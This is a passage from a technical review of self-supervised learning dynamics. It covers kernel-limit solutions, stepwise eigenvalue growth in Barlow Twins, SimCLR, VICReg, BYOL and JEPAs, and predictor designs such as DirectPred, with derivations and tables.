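where $P$ is the matrix that swaps every view with its partner. Any eigenvector $g$ of $\Gamma$ with a nonzero eigenvalue $\gamma$ is a weighted sum of the gradients, so we can write it as $g=\Phi^\top\tilde K^{-1/2}b$. Substituting this into $\Gamma g=\gamma g$ gives $K_\Gamma b=\gamma b$, with

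$$K_\Gamma=\tilde K^{-1/2}Z\tilde K^{-1/2},\qquad Z=\frac1{2n}\tilde KP\tilde K .$$

This simplifies to $K_\Gamma=\frac1{2n}\tilde K^{1/2}P\tilde K^{1/2}$. Its nonzero eigenvalues are those of $\Gamma$. If $b_1,\dots,b_d$ are its top eigenvectors and $k(x)$ is the list of kernel values between an image $x$ and the $2n$ training views, the final embedding is

$$f(x)=U\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\gamma_1^{-1/2},\dots,\gamma_d^{-1/2}\big)\,[b_1\dots b_d]^\top\tilde K^{-1/2}k(x),$$

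where $U$ is an arbitrary rotation. The critical times keep their earlier formula, with the eigenvalues of $K_\Gamma$ in place of those of the pixel matrix. The solution also still has the smallest weights of any that reaches zero loss.

For example, take two images with two views each. Let the kernel be 1 between a view and itself, 0.8 between two views of one image and 0.5 between views of different images. $K_\Gamma$ then has eigenvalues 0.7, 0.2, −0.05 and −0.05. The first function the network learns equals 1 on all four views, so it does not distinguish the images. This happens because the simplified loss does not subtract the mean of the embeddings. The second function equals 1 on both views of the first image and −1 on both views of the second. If both eigenvalues of $C$ start at $10^{-6}$, their critical times are about 2.5 and 8.6. A new image with kernel values of 0.8 to the first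 image's views and 0.5 to the second's gets the embedding (0.93, 0.75), close to the first image's (1, 1).

The formula also covers CLIP, which trains one network on images and another on their captions. The two networks share no weights, so the kernel between an image and a caption is zero, but $K_\Gamma$ between them is nonzero because $P$ links each image to its caption.

### The resemblance to kernel PCA

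Kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA) applies PCA to $\phi(x)$ by finding the top eigenvectors of a kernel matrix. If the two views of every image are identical, $P$ has no effect and $K_\Gamma$ is $\tilde K/2n$. The network then learns the leading components of its own kernel, rescaled to equal variance. When the views differ, $P$ gives more weight to functions that agree across views. $K_\Gamma$ can have negative eigenvalues, so it is not strictly a kernel matrix.

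This dependence on the views can make a large difference. Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data*, generated points from two intersecting discs in three dimensions, one disc per class. A two-dimensional representation from kernel PCA carried little information about the class, and adding unlabelled points did not help. VICReg almost separated the classes after training on 1,000 unlabelled points, whether the augmentation hid random coordinates or rotated points within their disc. Unlike hiding random coordinates, the rotation relies on class information that would not be available for a real augmentation.

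### Losses that leave the outputs uncoupled

A fixed kernel does not lead to this solution for every loss. Esser, Mukherjee and Ghoshdastidar (2023), in *Representation Learning Dynamics of Self-Supervised Models*, studied two simple ones,

$$-\sum_iu(x_i)^\top u(x_i^+)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_iu(x_i)^\top\big(u(x_i^-)-u(x_i^+)\big),$$

where $u$ is the embedding, $x_i^+$ another view of image $i$ and $x_i^-$ an unrelated image. In the kernel limit, a weight change that alters one output leaves the others alone. In regression this does no harm, because each output has its own labels to fit. Here there are no labels, so all outputs follow the same linear equation, and the fastest-growing function comes to dominate every one of them. The embedding collapses to one dimension. It also grows without limit.

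These losses lack the quartic term that, in Barlow Twins, stops the growth and pushes each new mode into an unused direction. Esser and colleagues suggest that InfoNCE would collapse in the same way, but their argument leaves out InfoNCE's quartic term. In the expansion by Ziyin and colleagues, that term lets several directions keep nonzero variance.

Limiting the sum of squared weights does not prevent the collapse, for the same reason as in Tian's deep linear networks. Requiring the weight matrices to have perpendicular unit columns does. For a two-layer linear network under this constraint, let $C$ be the symmetric part of $\sum_i x_i(x_i^--x_i^+)^\top$, let $\Lambda$ be the diagonal matrix of its eigenvalues, and let the rows of $q$ be the network's responses to its eigenvectors. Then

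$$\frac{dq}{dt}=-2\left[2\Lambda q-\Lambda qq^\top q-qq^\top\Lambda q\right].$$

The hidden layer's width does not appear in this equation. If the responses start out perpendicular, the size $r$ of the response to an eigenvector with eigenvalue $-\gamma$ follows

$$\frac{dr}{dt}=4\gamma r(1-r^2),$$

so $r^2$ traces the same logistic curve as a Barlow Twins eigenvalue. But $r$ is a weight, and it is the weights that all end at 1. The variance of the embedding along each learned direction therefore ends in proportion to the data's, and the final spectrum is not flat. Esser and colleagues prove where training ends only for a single output, which converges to the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue, or to zero if all the eigenvalues are positive.

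They also show that a wide nonlinear network under this constraint starts out close to the linear one, and they conjecture that it stays close. In their simulations, the gap shrank with width for tanh units and, more slowly, for ReLU units, but it grew for sigmoid units. The tanh result follows from the constraint, which spreads an input of length $\lVert x\rVert$ over $h$ hidden units. Each unit therefore receives about $\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt h$, and tanh is almost linear near zero. Such a network is nearly linear in its inputs as well as its weights, so it cannot learn the nonlinear functions that make the kernel theory useful.

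### When the kernel stays nearly constant

Consider a network with one hidden layer of $M$ units, $f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt M}\sum_m w_m\psi(v_m\cdot x)$. If training moves the weights a total distance of at most $R$, the kernel changes by at most about $R^2/\sqrt M$. This bound holds for any loss, but $R$ depends on the loss. For squared error, $R$ does not grow with the width, so the kernel of a very wide network hardly changes. Theorists had often assumed the same for self-supervised losses.

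Anil, Esser and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *When can we Approximate Wide Contrastive Models with Neural Tangent Kernels*, found that whether the approximation holds depends on how the loss measures similarity. Their counterexample uses dot products, a contrastive loss that is linear in them, and a linear network with one input and one output, $f(x)=ux$. The loss keeps falling as $u$ grows, so $u$ grows exponentially. After a time proportional to $\log M$ it reaches about $\sqrt M$, which is large enough to change the kernel. The kernel and $u$ then speed up each other's growth, and both diverge in finite time. Anil and colleagues prove that for some datasets the divergence happens before time $\log M$ with probability at least $1-25/\sqrt M$, so extra width delays it only slightly.

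SimCLR uses cosine similarity, so longer embeddings do not lower its loss. Anil and colleagues prove that, with cosine similarity, the kernel of a network of width $M$ changes by at most order $M^{-1/6}(\log M)^3$ during the first $M^{1/6}$ steps. This guarantee is weak at any realistic width. It covers only the first 10 steps for a network with a million hidden units, and even ignoring constants, the bound falls below 1 only at widths above about $10^{34}$. In experiments on 1,000 handwritten digits, the kernel changed less in wider networks under cosine similarity, with one hidden layer or three. With dot-product similarity, it diverged at both depths.

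Even with a constant kernel, SimCLR would have no closed-form solution, because dividing by the embeddings' lengths makes the equations nonlinear. To bring the problem closer to PCA, Anil and colleagues add an orthogonality constraint on the output layer and modify the cosine loss. The matrix whose principal components the output layer should find then changes by at most order $t/\sqrt M$ in $t$ steps. But the output layer is learning while this matrix changes, and they leave open whether full training ends at the PCA solution.

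For Barlow Twins, Fleissner and colleagues prove that the kernel stays nearly constant until the loss has converged, in networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation. The theorem requires the initial kernel matrix to be positive definite and the initial loss to be below 1. The loss condition excludes the initialisations that produce stepwise learning, because each step lowers the simplified loss by 1 and a network that starts below 1 has less than one full step left. To meet this condition, a network with 50 outputs must start with cross-correlation eigenvalues within about 0.14 of 1 on average.

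Fleissner and colleagues believe the condition is unnecessary, and they did not impose it in their experiments on up to 1,000 handwritten digits. With about 1,000 or more hidden units, the kernel barely changed during training. The number of training epochs hardly depended on the width, and the learned representations moved closer to the kernel model's as the network got wider. The theorem does not cover deep networks or VICReg. It also does not show that training from a general initialisation leads to the top eigenvectors of $K_\Gamma$, which has only been argued informally even for the linear model.

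### Small starting weights and a fixed kernel

Stepwise learning needs outputs that start close to zero. The usual way to get them is to shrink all the initial weights, but small weights then have to grow a lot, which changes the kernel because it depends on the weights.

A linear network with one input and one output shows how the two requirements conflict. Write it as $f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt M}(w\cdot v)\,x$, with independent starting weights of standard deviation $\alpha$. Its kernel is $\frac1M(\lVert w\rVert^2+\lVert v\rVert^2)\,xx'$. Under gradient flow, the quantity $(\lVert w\rVert^2+\lVert v\rVert^2)^2-4(w\cdot v)^2$ never changes. If the average product of the two views' inputs is 1, the embedding eigenvalue starts at about $\lambda_0=\alpha^4$ and ends at 1, and over that time the kernel grows by a factor of

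$$\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{\lambda_0M}} .$$

| Hidden units $M$ | Kernel growth, $\lambda_0=10^{-3}$ | Kernel growth, $\lambda_0=10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.41 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 1.05 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 1.41 |

A network can therefore have a small initialisation and keep a nearly fixed kernel, but only if its width is much larger than $1/\lambda_0$. Simon and colleagues tuned the starting weights of their ResNets to show clear steps, aiming for a top eigenvalue of about $10^{-3}$ for Barlow Twins and VICReg and $10^{-6}$ for SimCLR.

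Their simplest nonlinear experiment is far outside the fixed-kernel regime. They trained a network with 2,048 ReLU units and 10 outputs on crops of 50 images, and expected its kernel to stay roughly constant because the network was fairly wide. But they also multiplied the starting weights by 0.0001, so the kernel had to grow by several orders of magnitude before the outputs could reach their final size. The network still learned in clear steps.

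If the kernel only grows by a constant factor, every eigenvalue of $K_\Gamma$ grows by the same factor and the eigenvectors don't change, so the predicted critical times are wrong but the predicted functions are right. If the kernel also changes shape, the predicted functions are wrong too.

### Which functions a ResNet learns

In the ResNets trained from small weights, the initial NTK agreed poorly with the observed learning, and Simon and colleagues left the theoretical curves out of their plots. They tested the identity claim with the kernel measured after training instead.

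They trained a ResNet-50 with 50 outputs on STL-10 with each of three losses, starting from moderately small weights. They then took 1,000 new pairs of views and computed the trained network's NTK on all 2,000 images. From this kernel they built $K_\Gamma$ and the predicted embedding. Each embedding consists of 50 functions, which span a 50-dimensional subspace of the 2,000-dimensional space of possible values on these images. If the rows of $Q$ and $Q'$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning two such subspaces, their overlap is

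$$a(Q,Q')=\frac1{50}\lVert QQ'^\top\rVert^2 .$$

This measure is 1 for identical subspaces and about 50/2,000 = 0.025 for random ones. It ignores rotations and rescaling of the embedding, so it tests which functions the network learned but not their eigenvalues.

| Overlap of the trained embedding with | Barlow Twins | SimCLR | VICReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from $K_\Gamma$, trained NTK | 0.615 | 0.517 | 0.592 |
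| Top 50 eigenvectors of the trained NTK alone | 0.510 | 0.450 | 0.481 |
| Random subspace | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The prediction captures a little over half of what each network learned, about 20 times more than chance. It also overlaps more with each network's embedding than the three networks' embeddings overlap with one another (0.405 to 0.504).

However, most of the agreement comes from the trained kernel, not from the theory of self-supervised learning. The second row, which uses no information about which images are paired, already reaches 0.45 to 0.51. Pairing the views adds 0.07 to 0.11. This gain is the part of the test that depends on $K_\Gamma$, and it is positive for all three losses, which modestly supports the theory.

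A kernel measured after training also cannot predict the result in advance, because computing it requires the trained weights. It even includes part of what it is meant to predict. The network's last layer computes each output as a weighted sum of the hidden values $h(x)$, so the gradient with respect to those weights is $h(x)$, and the kernel includes the term $h(x)\cdot h(x')$. Training tends to enlarge the hidden directions that the outputs use, so the kernel's top eigenvectors will probably resemble the embedding even if the theory is wrong. A forecast would have to use a kernel from early in training or the initial kernel, which Simon and colleagues say generally did worse, though still better than chance.

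There is reason to think that the final kernel carries information about the training path. Atanasov and colleagues found in 2021 that the kernel of supervised ResNets with small starting weights changes greatly during training, yet kernel regression with the final kernel predicts the trained function well. The self-supervised result is similar but weaker.

Two approximations may have lowered the overlap. The full kernel of a network with 50 outputs has a 50 × 50 block for every pair of images, which was too large to compute, so Simon and colleagues used the kernel of the average output, multiplied by $\sqrt{50}$. This makes no difference in the infinite-width limit, but the outputs of a trained ResNet can have different kernels. The second approximation was the finite sample of 1,000 pairs, to which they attribute much of the missing overlap. Repeating the test with more pairs could check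 this.

### Kernels that change during training

A theory of how the kernel changes could make it possible to predict the kernel instead of measuring it. *Task-Driven Kernel Flows* (2026) derives an equation for the kernel of a wide network whose output layer learns much faster than its features. If the network has $C$ outputs and is trained with weight decay on labels from $C$ classes, the kernel can only converge to rank $C$ or below. In a stylised self-supervised version of the model, the loss expands the spectrum instead of compressing it.

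Calder and Lee (2026), in *Dynamics Over Landscape*, study SimCLR-style training in networks of finite width, without assuming a fixed kernel. They first show that the loss alone cannot explain what the networks learn. An embedding is a stationary point of the loss if it sends all views of an image to the same point and the images to a symmetric set of points on the sphere, even if images from different classes share a point. They also claim that these arrangements are local minima, but their proof covers only perturbations that move all the images at one point together. It does not rule out that repulsion between those images would split the group.

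The path of training therefore has to select the representation, as it does among the zero-loss solutions of Barlow Twins. If $z_i$ is the embedding of image $i$ and $L_i$ its share of the loss, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=-\frac1n\sum_jK_{ij}(t)\,\nabla L_j(z_j).$$

The kernel $K$ adds part of each image's gradient to the updates of the other images' embeddings. If $K$ were the identity matrix, each embedding would follow only its own gradient, and the network's architecture would have no influence.

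Calder and Lee prove that clusters of images become linearly separable in finite time once the kernel couples images within a cluster sufficiently more strongly than images in different clusters. The proof uses one-dimensional embeddings, squared distance in place of cosine similarity and a fixed set of augmented views, and it makes a restrictive assumption about how augmentation connects the images. In their experiments on synthetic shapes, photographs, text and differential equations, this difference in coupling rose sharply before the clusters separated.

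Unlike Simon and colleagues' result, Calder and Lee's applies to kernels that change, but it doesn't give the order of modes, critical times or final eigenvalues. It also doesn't explain why training brings the kernel to the threshold. Calder and Lee measure the kernel on the network as it trains, so their condition too depends on a kernel that nobody can yet calculate from the data and the starting weights.

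## Eigenvalues tracked while deep networks train

Nobody can yet calculate the kernel of a trained ResNet in advance, but testing whether modes grow one at a time doesn't require it. We can instead pause training at intervals, pass a set of images through the network, and compute the eigenvalues of the embeddings' covariance or cross-correlation matrix. The first tests in deep networks were by Tian and colleagues (2021) on BYOL and Simon and colleagues (2023) on Barlow Twins, SimCLR and VICReg.

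### From one hidden layer to a ResNet-50

Simon and colleagues started with the network of 2,048 ReLU units, which learned in clear steps on the simplified Barlow Twins loss. They then trained a ResNet-50 with a projector on the full STL-10 dataset, using three losses and multiplying all the starting weights by a small factor:

| Loss | Starting weights multiplied by | Batch size | Epochs | Other changes from their standard run |
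|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.093 | 64 | 320 | Equal weight on all entries of the loss, no batch normalisation before the loss |
| SimCLR | 0.087 | 256 | 320 | Learning rate 0.01 instead of 0.5 |
| VICReg | 0.133 | 256 | 500 | Learning rate 0.25 instead of 0.5 |

The Barlow Twins, SimCLR and VICReg networks all learned in steps, with the loss dropping and the embeddings gaining a dimension at each one. SimCLR and VICReg are the harder test, because Simon and colleagues altered the Barlow Twins loss to resemble the one they had solved but left the other two losses unchanged. They also tuned the initialization factors to make the steps clear, so the runs show that a ResNet can learn in steps but don't establish that this is typical. Linear classifiers on these networks scored a few percent below those on networks with standard settings.

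With standard starting weights and learning rates, the results are less clear, and the eigenvalues are no longer uniformly small at the start. Histograms taken during training still show two clusters, one of eigenvalues that have grown and one of those that have not, with few in between. Eigenvalues move from the low cluster to the high one as training continues, though many remain in the low cluster late in training. With Barlow Twins and VICReg, they seem to move a few at a time. SimCLR showed more distinct steps, visible even in the loss curve. This difference surprised Simon and colleagues, who invited others to try to replicate it.

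The linear Barlow Twins model also predicts this blurring, because a larger start shortens the wait for each mode but not its climb from 0.1 to 0.9:

| Starting eigenvalue | Climb time divided by waiting time | Largest ratio of two $\gamma$ values at which their climbs stay separate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| 0.001 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.14 |

For ten modes to stay fully separate from a start of 0.001, roughly the value in the small-start Barlow Twins and VICReg runs, the tenth would need a $\gamma$ about 360 times smaller than the first, and would appear about 360 times later. The theory therefore leads us to expect overlapping growth in a network with 128 or 512 output dimensions. Overlapping growth is also a weaker test of the theory, because many other accounts of training would predict a gradual sweep from large eigenvalues to small ones.

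### Steps in the hidden layers

Simon and colleagues repeated the small-start measurements on the hidden representations, which their theory does not cover. With all three losses, the hidden eigenvalues rose in steps at the same times as the embedding eigenvalues.

Adding a second layer to the one-number Barlow Twins model suggests why. If $f(x)=w_2w_1x$ and $\gamma=1$, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt}=4w_2^2w_1(1-w_1^2w_2^2),\qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt}=4w_1^2w_2(1-w_1^2w_2^2).$$

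The difference $w_1^2-w_2^2$ never changes. If both weights start small and equal, they must therefore grow together, and the hidden value $w_1x$ grows at the same moment as the output. If the first weight starts large, the output still has a sudden rise but the hidden value hardly changes:

| Starting weights | Starting embedding eigenvalue | Change in $w_1^2$ | Time until the embedding eigenvalue rises |
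|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1=w_2=0.032$ | 0.000001 | From 0.001 to 1 | About 125 |
| $w_1=1$, $w_2=0.001$ | 0.000001 | From 1 to 1.6 | Less than 2 |

The steps that Simon and colleagues saw in the hidden spectrum are therefore what a linear network would produce if all its layers started with small weights. They reported these steps only for runs that started this way. With ordinary starting weights, the embeddings could still learn in steps while the hidden spectrum was broad from the beginning.

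Demirel, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *λ-JEPA*, prove a related result for a supervised linear network with two weight matrices. As in the two-layer contrastive model, $W_2^\top W_2-W_1W_1^\top$ keeps its starting value. If that value is $-cI$ with $c>0$, no singular value of the encoder $W_1$ can fall below $\sqrt c$, so the hidden representation of suitably varied inputs has full rank throughout training. The balance between layers can therefore matter as much as their overall scale, and multiplying every weight by the same factor tests only the scale.

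### BYOL

In a footnote, Simon and colleagues report that they "did not immediately see stepwise learning with BYOL". In earlier BYOL runs on STL-10 with a ResNet-18, Tian and colleagues plotted the logarithms of the eigenvalues of the online network's output correlation matrix. Some eigenvalues grew while others shrank towards zero.

The predictor's eigenvalues split in a similar way, with the leading ones growing and the negative ones rising towards zero. The linear theory predicts both changes. In its equation for the predictor's eigenvalues, a small eigenvalue above the threshold set by weight decay grows, and a negative one rises to zero. The predictor also became more symmetric during training even when it wasn't constrained to be, which makes the theory's assumption of a symmetric predictor more plausible.

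The same equation may explain the missing steps. Tian and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.03 and a weight decay of 0.0004, which correspond to $\eta=0.013$ in the theory's units. With $\tau=1$ and an augmentation variance of 0.25, modes that start below about 0.014 vanish. A smaller starting scale, which sharpens the steps in Barlow Twins, moves BYOL's modes towards this threshold. Even without weight decay, a mode's waiting time grows in proportion to $1/w(0)$ rather than its logarithm, so some modes may not appear within ordinary training. This explanation is a guess, because Simon and colleagues give no further details of their BYOL runs.

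In *Towards a Unified Theoretical Understanding of Non-contrastive Learning via Rank Differential Mechanism*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured the effective rank of a ResNet-18's outputs throughout training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained it with BYOL, SimSiam, DINO and SwAV, which trains the network to match cluster assignments across views. With all four methods, the effective rank of the online branch rose steadily after an initial warm-up and stayed below that of the target branch throughout training.

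Zhuo and colleagues attribute the growth to this difference in rank. The predictor, or the equivalent asymmetry in DINO and SwAV, shrinks the small eigenvalues of the online output more than the large ones. The loss then pulls the online output back towards the target, which lifts the small eigenvalues most. Suppose each update moves the online outputs a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to the target, and the predictor is optimal. In their derivation, an online eigenvalue then grows by a factor of

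$$1-\alpha^2+\alpha^2\,\frac{\lambda^z}{\lambda^p},$$

where $\lambda^z$ and $\lambda^p$ are the matching eigenvalues of the target and online outputs. For $\alpha=0.1$, a direction whose predictor eigenvalue is 0.8 grows by 0.6% and one whose predictor eigenvalue is 0.29 grows by 11%. Weak directions catch up with strong ones, whereas in the linear Barlow Twins model the strong directions grow first. A rising effective rank is compatible with both.

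The derivation treats the outputs as free to move in any direction, so it covers nonlinear encoders but does not account for what the architecture can learn. Zhuo and colleagues also trained a symmetric network that subtracts the mean output but has no predictor. It avoided complete collapse, but its outputs had fewer effective dimensions than SimSiam's. Its loss kept falling, while SimSiam's stayed higher and did not fall consistently, so the loss would have been a poor guide to the spectrum.

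### Measuring whether eigenvectors align

The theory can separate the modes of BYOL only if the predictor $W_p$ and the embedding correlations share eigenvectors. Tian and colleagues tested this by computing the cosine of the angle between each eigenvector $u_j$ of the embedding correlations and $W_pu_j$. A cosine of 1 means that $u_j$ is also an eigenvector of the predictor. The cosines rose towards 1 during training, whether or not they forced the predictor to be symmetric.

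Zhuo and colleagues extended the test to methods without a predictor by comparing the correlation matrices of the online and target outputs. Alignment was high in all four methods. It varied most in DINO, where the strength of output sharpening changes during training, but stayed above 0.7. When they compared the target correlations within one view with those across two views, the scores ranged from 0.962 for DINO on CIFAR-100 to 0.998 for SimSiam on CIFAR-10.

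A vector can score high without being close to an eigenvector. If a matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 0.5, a vector exactly halfway between its two eigenvectors is as far from an eigenvector as possible, but still scores 0.95. With eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, it scores 0.71. In many dimensions, the score expected by chance depends on how concentrated the spectrum is. If 50 of 512 directions share all the variance equally, a random vector scores about 0.31, so DINO's 0.7 would be well above chance.

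The scores near 1 have a simpler explanation. The within-view and cross-view matrices differ only by the variance that augmentation adds to the outputs, and training reduces that variance by making the views agree, so the two matrices would become similar in any successful run. The alignment between predictor and embeddings is better evidence for the theory because it doesn't follow from the definitions. It supports treating the modes separately, but we can't infer from it which image features the modes represent.

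### Vision transformers and JEPAs

Later studies have moved to vision transformers, and most record the effective rank instead of individual eigenvalues. De Melo Costa and colleagues logged it by epoch for I-JEPA on ImageNet-100, with two sizes of vision transformer. Once the representation escaped collapse, its effective rank almost never fell. Their linearised equations describe only the escape, so they don't predict this later behaviour.

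The rank does not always rise. *Beyond Isotropy in JEPAs* (2026) compares two JEPAs trained on ImageNet-100. The effective rank of HamJEPA, the paper's new method, rose along with its accuracy. The other model used SIGReg, a penalty that pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction. Its effective rank fell while its accuracy improved modestly. These results come from a small number of checkpoints, and the effective rank is computed from only the 256 largest eigenvalues.

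The loss also affects rank in a smaller controlled comparison. In *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026) trained a small vision transformer on STL-10 for 200 epochs with different combinations of loss terms, using five random seeds for each. The effective rank of the projector's 256 outputs ended at 166 with the SimCLR loss alone and at 16 with latent prediction alone, though linear classifiers reached about 42% accuracy in both cases. When they combined squared distance between views, latent prediction and SIGReg, the rank levelled off early and ended at 9.4, but accuracy was higher, at 49.2%.

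They describe the combination of squared distance and latent prediction, without a regulariser, as collapsed, but their table lists its effective rank as 164.5. Effective rank depends on the shape of a spectrum but not on its overall size, so embeddings that have shrunk almost to a point can still have a high effective rank. They do not say whether this happened, which makes the result hard to interpret.

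That insensitivity to scale also limits what rank curves can show about stepwise learning. Ten equal eigenvalues of 0.001 have an effective rank of 10. When the first grows to 1, the effective rank falls to 2.8, and it climbs back towards 10 as the others grow to 1. If a network learned perfectly in steps, its effective rank would therefore dip and then rise. Zhuo and colleagues' curves, which begin their steady rise only after a warm-up, may include such a dip.

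The effective rank can also rise when no new mode appears. For example, it is 2.6 for eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 0.25, and rises to 2.9 if the largest shrinks to 1. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* (2026), a descriptive study of a vision transformer over 100 epochs, reports both the effective rank and the spectrum. The effective rank rose in nearly all layers. In the last layer's summary token, a vector that represents the whole image, the leading eigenvalues became less dominant between epochs 20 and 100. The spectra come from only three epochs, which is enough to show this flattening but not whether modes appeared one at a time.

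Demirel and colleagues measured a quantity closer to the theory's assumptions, the neural tangent kernel, in a vision transformer during 100 epochs of self-supervised training on ImageNet-100. The kernel changed substantially early on and then stabilised. A theory that uses the initial kernel would therefore be inaccurate during the period when the linear account predicts that the leading modes emerge. Because the kernel later stabilises, a kernel measured partway through training might still predict the slower modes before they emerge.

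### Other reasons for gradual growth

Simon and colleagues argue that their result probably does not depend on a linear model. Their simplified loss is the same for an embedding $f$ and its negative $-f$. For a single mode with rescaled weight $s$, the loss is $(1-s^2)^2$, which has a peak at zero and equally good minima at 1 and −1. The gradient vanishes at the peak, so a mode that starts near it leaves slowly. In linearised supervised learning, the loss is quadratic and its only minimum is at the correct label, so each mode starts moving at once. Physicists call settling into one of several equivalent states spontaneous symmetry breaking. Landau used the growth equation that follows from this loss in 1944 to study the onset of turbulence.

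If this is right, growth from a small start would tend to happen in steps in many networks, whether or not a fixed kernel described them. Simon and colleagues conjecture this for networks with a linear output layer and a suitable loss. The argument helps explain why ResNets learn in steps far outside the kernel regime, but it also means that the steps are weak evidence for the kernel theory.

Depth is another possible cause of the steps. Saxe's networks learn in steps with only two layers and a supervised loss. Theorists describe such training as moving from saddle to saddle. A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. Martin and colleagues show that between jumps, the weights of their two-layer network form the best approximation to the data that uses only the modes learned so far. Each of these approximations is a saddle, and the network stays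 near one during each long wait between jumps.

*Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) solves for the hidden spectrum of a two-layer linear network that learns to imitate a teacher network. At the start of training, the hidden spectrum falls off at the same rate as the input spectrum. The modes then acquire a component from the teacher, starting with the leading modes, and their ranking by size never changes. The hidden eigenvalues of such a network would grow in order even though its training uses no positive pairs.

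Networks trained to reconstruct their input can also learn in sequence. In *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders* (2022), a nonlinear autoencoder with a single hidden layer learns the principal components of its data one after another. Simon and colleagues suspect that masked autoencoders and other masked-image models would also gain hidden dimensions in steps if trained from small initial weights. The autoencoder result makes this more plausible, but masked-image models are much deeper and predict patches missing from their input.

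The transformer architecture has its own version. Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, analyse attention layers with diagonal weight matrices, so that the output depends on products $u_iv_i$ of pairs of weights. Write $g_i$ for the downhill slope of the loss with respect to product $i$. The sum $w_i=u_i+v_i$ then follows

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt}=g_iw_i .$$

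While all the weights are tiny, each $g_i$ is nearly constant. Weights of starting size $\alpha$ therefore become large after a time of about $\ln(1/\alpha)/|g_i|$, so the product with the steepest slope grows large first. For $\alpha=0.01$ and a slope of 2, this takes about 2.3 units of time. The network's output has then changed, which changes the slopes of the remaining products, and the process repeats. Under further assumptions about the path of training, Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that at most one new product becomes active in each stage.

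They also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with ordinary settings and full weight matrices. In the attention layers, the difference between the current and starting weights had low rank, and this rank grew gradually, more visibly on ImageNet. The rank of a weight change need not match the rank of a representation, but the result does show that gradual rank growth occurs in transformers without the small initial weights or diagonal weight matrices that the proof requires.

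Theory does not yet fully account for these observations in deep nonlinear networks. According to *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025), which cites Simon and colleagues' experiments as part of its motivation, earlier proofs for deep nonlinear networks all relied on an equivalence to linear networks. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists a proof covering all of training in deeper networks as an open problem.

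Varying the scale of the initial weights could help separate the effects of depth from those of the self-supervised loss. In the single-layer Barlow Twins model, halving the initial weights adds only $0.17/\gamma$ to every waiting time. In the two-layer model with equal small weights, halving them multiplies the waiting time by four. Simon and colleagues tracked each loss at one small scale and one standard scale, but they also changed the learning rate or other settings between the two, so their curves can't be used to separate the effects of depth and loss.

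### Which modes are growing

The measurements are good evidence for the sequence claim in ResNets that start from small weights and train with Barlow Twins, SimCLR or VICReg. With standard settings, the two bands support a looser version, in which groups of directions cross over as training continues. For BYOL, the evidence supports a split between growing and vanishing directions, and for JEPAs it covers only the effective rank.

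These curves don't show which images have high or low values along each direction, because the eigenvalue computation discards that information. Two networks whose steps come at the same times could have identical eigenvalue plots even if one learns to separate bright photographs from dark ones before it learns to separate animals from vehicles, and the other learns these in the opposite order.

Eigenvalues plotted in order of size are also ambiguous, because two directions can swap ranks between measurements. The third-largest eigenvalue at epoch 10 may therefore belong to a different direction from the third-largest at epoch 50. Following a mode through training requires tracking its eigenvector as well as its eigenvalue.

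Simon and colleagues compared predicted and learned functions only after training, using the trained network's kernel. A stronger test would be to save the network after each step, identify the function that had just appeared, and check whether it matched the next eigenvector of $K_\Gamma$, computed from a kernel measured before the step.

A simpler check uses only the eigenvalue curves. In the linear Barlow Twins model, the same $\gamma$ sets how fast an eigenvalue grows and how long it stays small beforehand, so if its starting size is known, its growth rate predicts the delay. If the measured delay in a trained ResNet didn't match this prediction, the network would be learning in steps for some reason other than the one the linear model gives.

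## Training methods changed on the theory's advice

Eigenvalue curves can match a theory by coincidence, so a harder test is to change the training method as the theory recommends and check for the predicted effect. Researchers have done this since 2021, mostly by changing the predictor, the projector and the loss. Although the theories predict eigenvalues, researchers usually report the accuracy of a linear classifier on the frozen backbone representation.

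### Predictors set by formula

In Tian and colleagues' linear BYOL model, the predictor comes to share the eigenvectors of the embeddings, and weight decay pulls each embedding eigenvalue $s$ towards $p^2/\alpha_p$, where $p$ is the predictor eigenvalue. A formula could then supply the matrix that gradient descent finds slowly. Their method, DirectPred, does not train the predictor at all. It keeps a running estimate of the correlation matrix $F$ of the predictor's inputs, computes its eigenvectors and eigenvalues $s_j$, and builds a predictor with the same eigenvectors and the eigenvalues

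$$p_j=\sqrt{s_j}+\epsilon\max_i s_i .$$

The constant $\epsilon$ strengthens the weakest modes so that they learn faster. With $\epsilon=0.1$, embedding eigenvalues of 1, 0.25 and 0.01 give predictor eigenvalues of 1.1, 0.6 and 0.2. Without the constant, the last would be 0.1.

Wang and colleagues, who include two of DirectPred's authors, simplified the method into DirectCopy. It sets the predictor to $F/\lVert F\rVert+\epsilon I$, which needs no eigenvectors. Both teams trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

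| Predictor | Tian et al., 60 epochs | Tian et al., 300 epochs | Wang et al., 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, trained | 59.4% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| DirectPred | 64.4% | 72.4% | 68.5% |
| DirectCopy | – | – | 68.8% |
| Two-layer, trained (BYOL's default) | 64.7% | 72.5% | 66.5% (published figure) |

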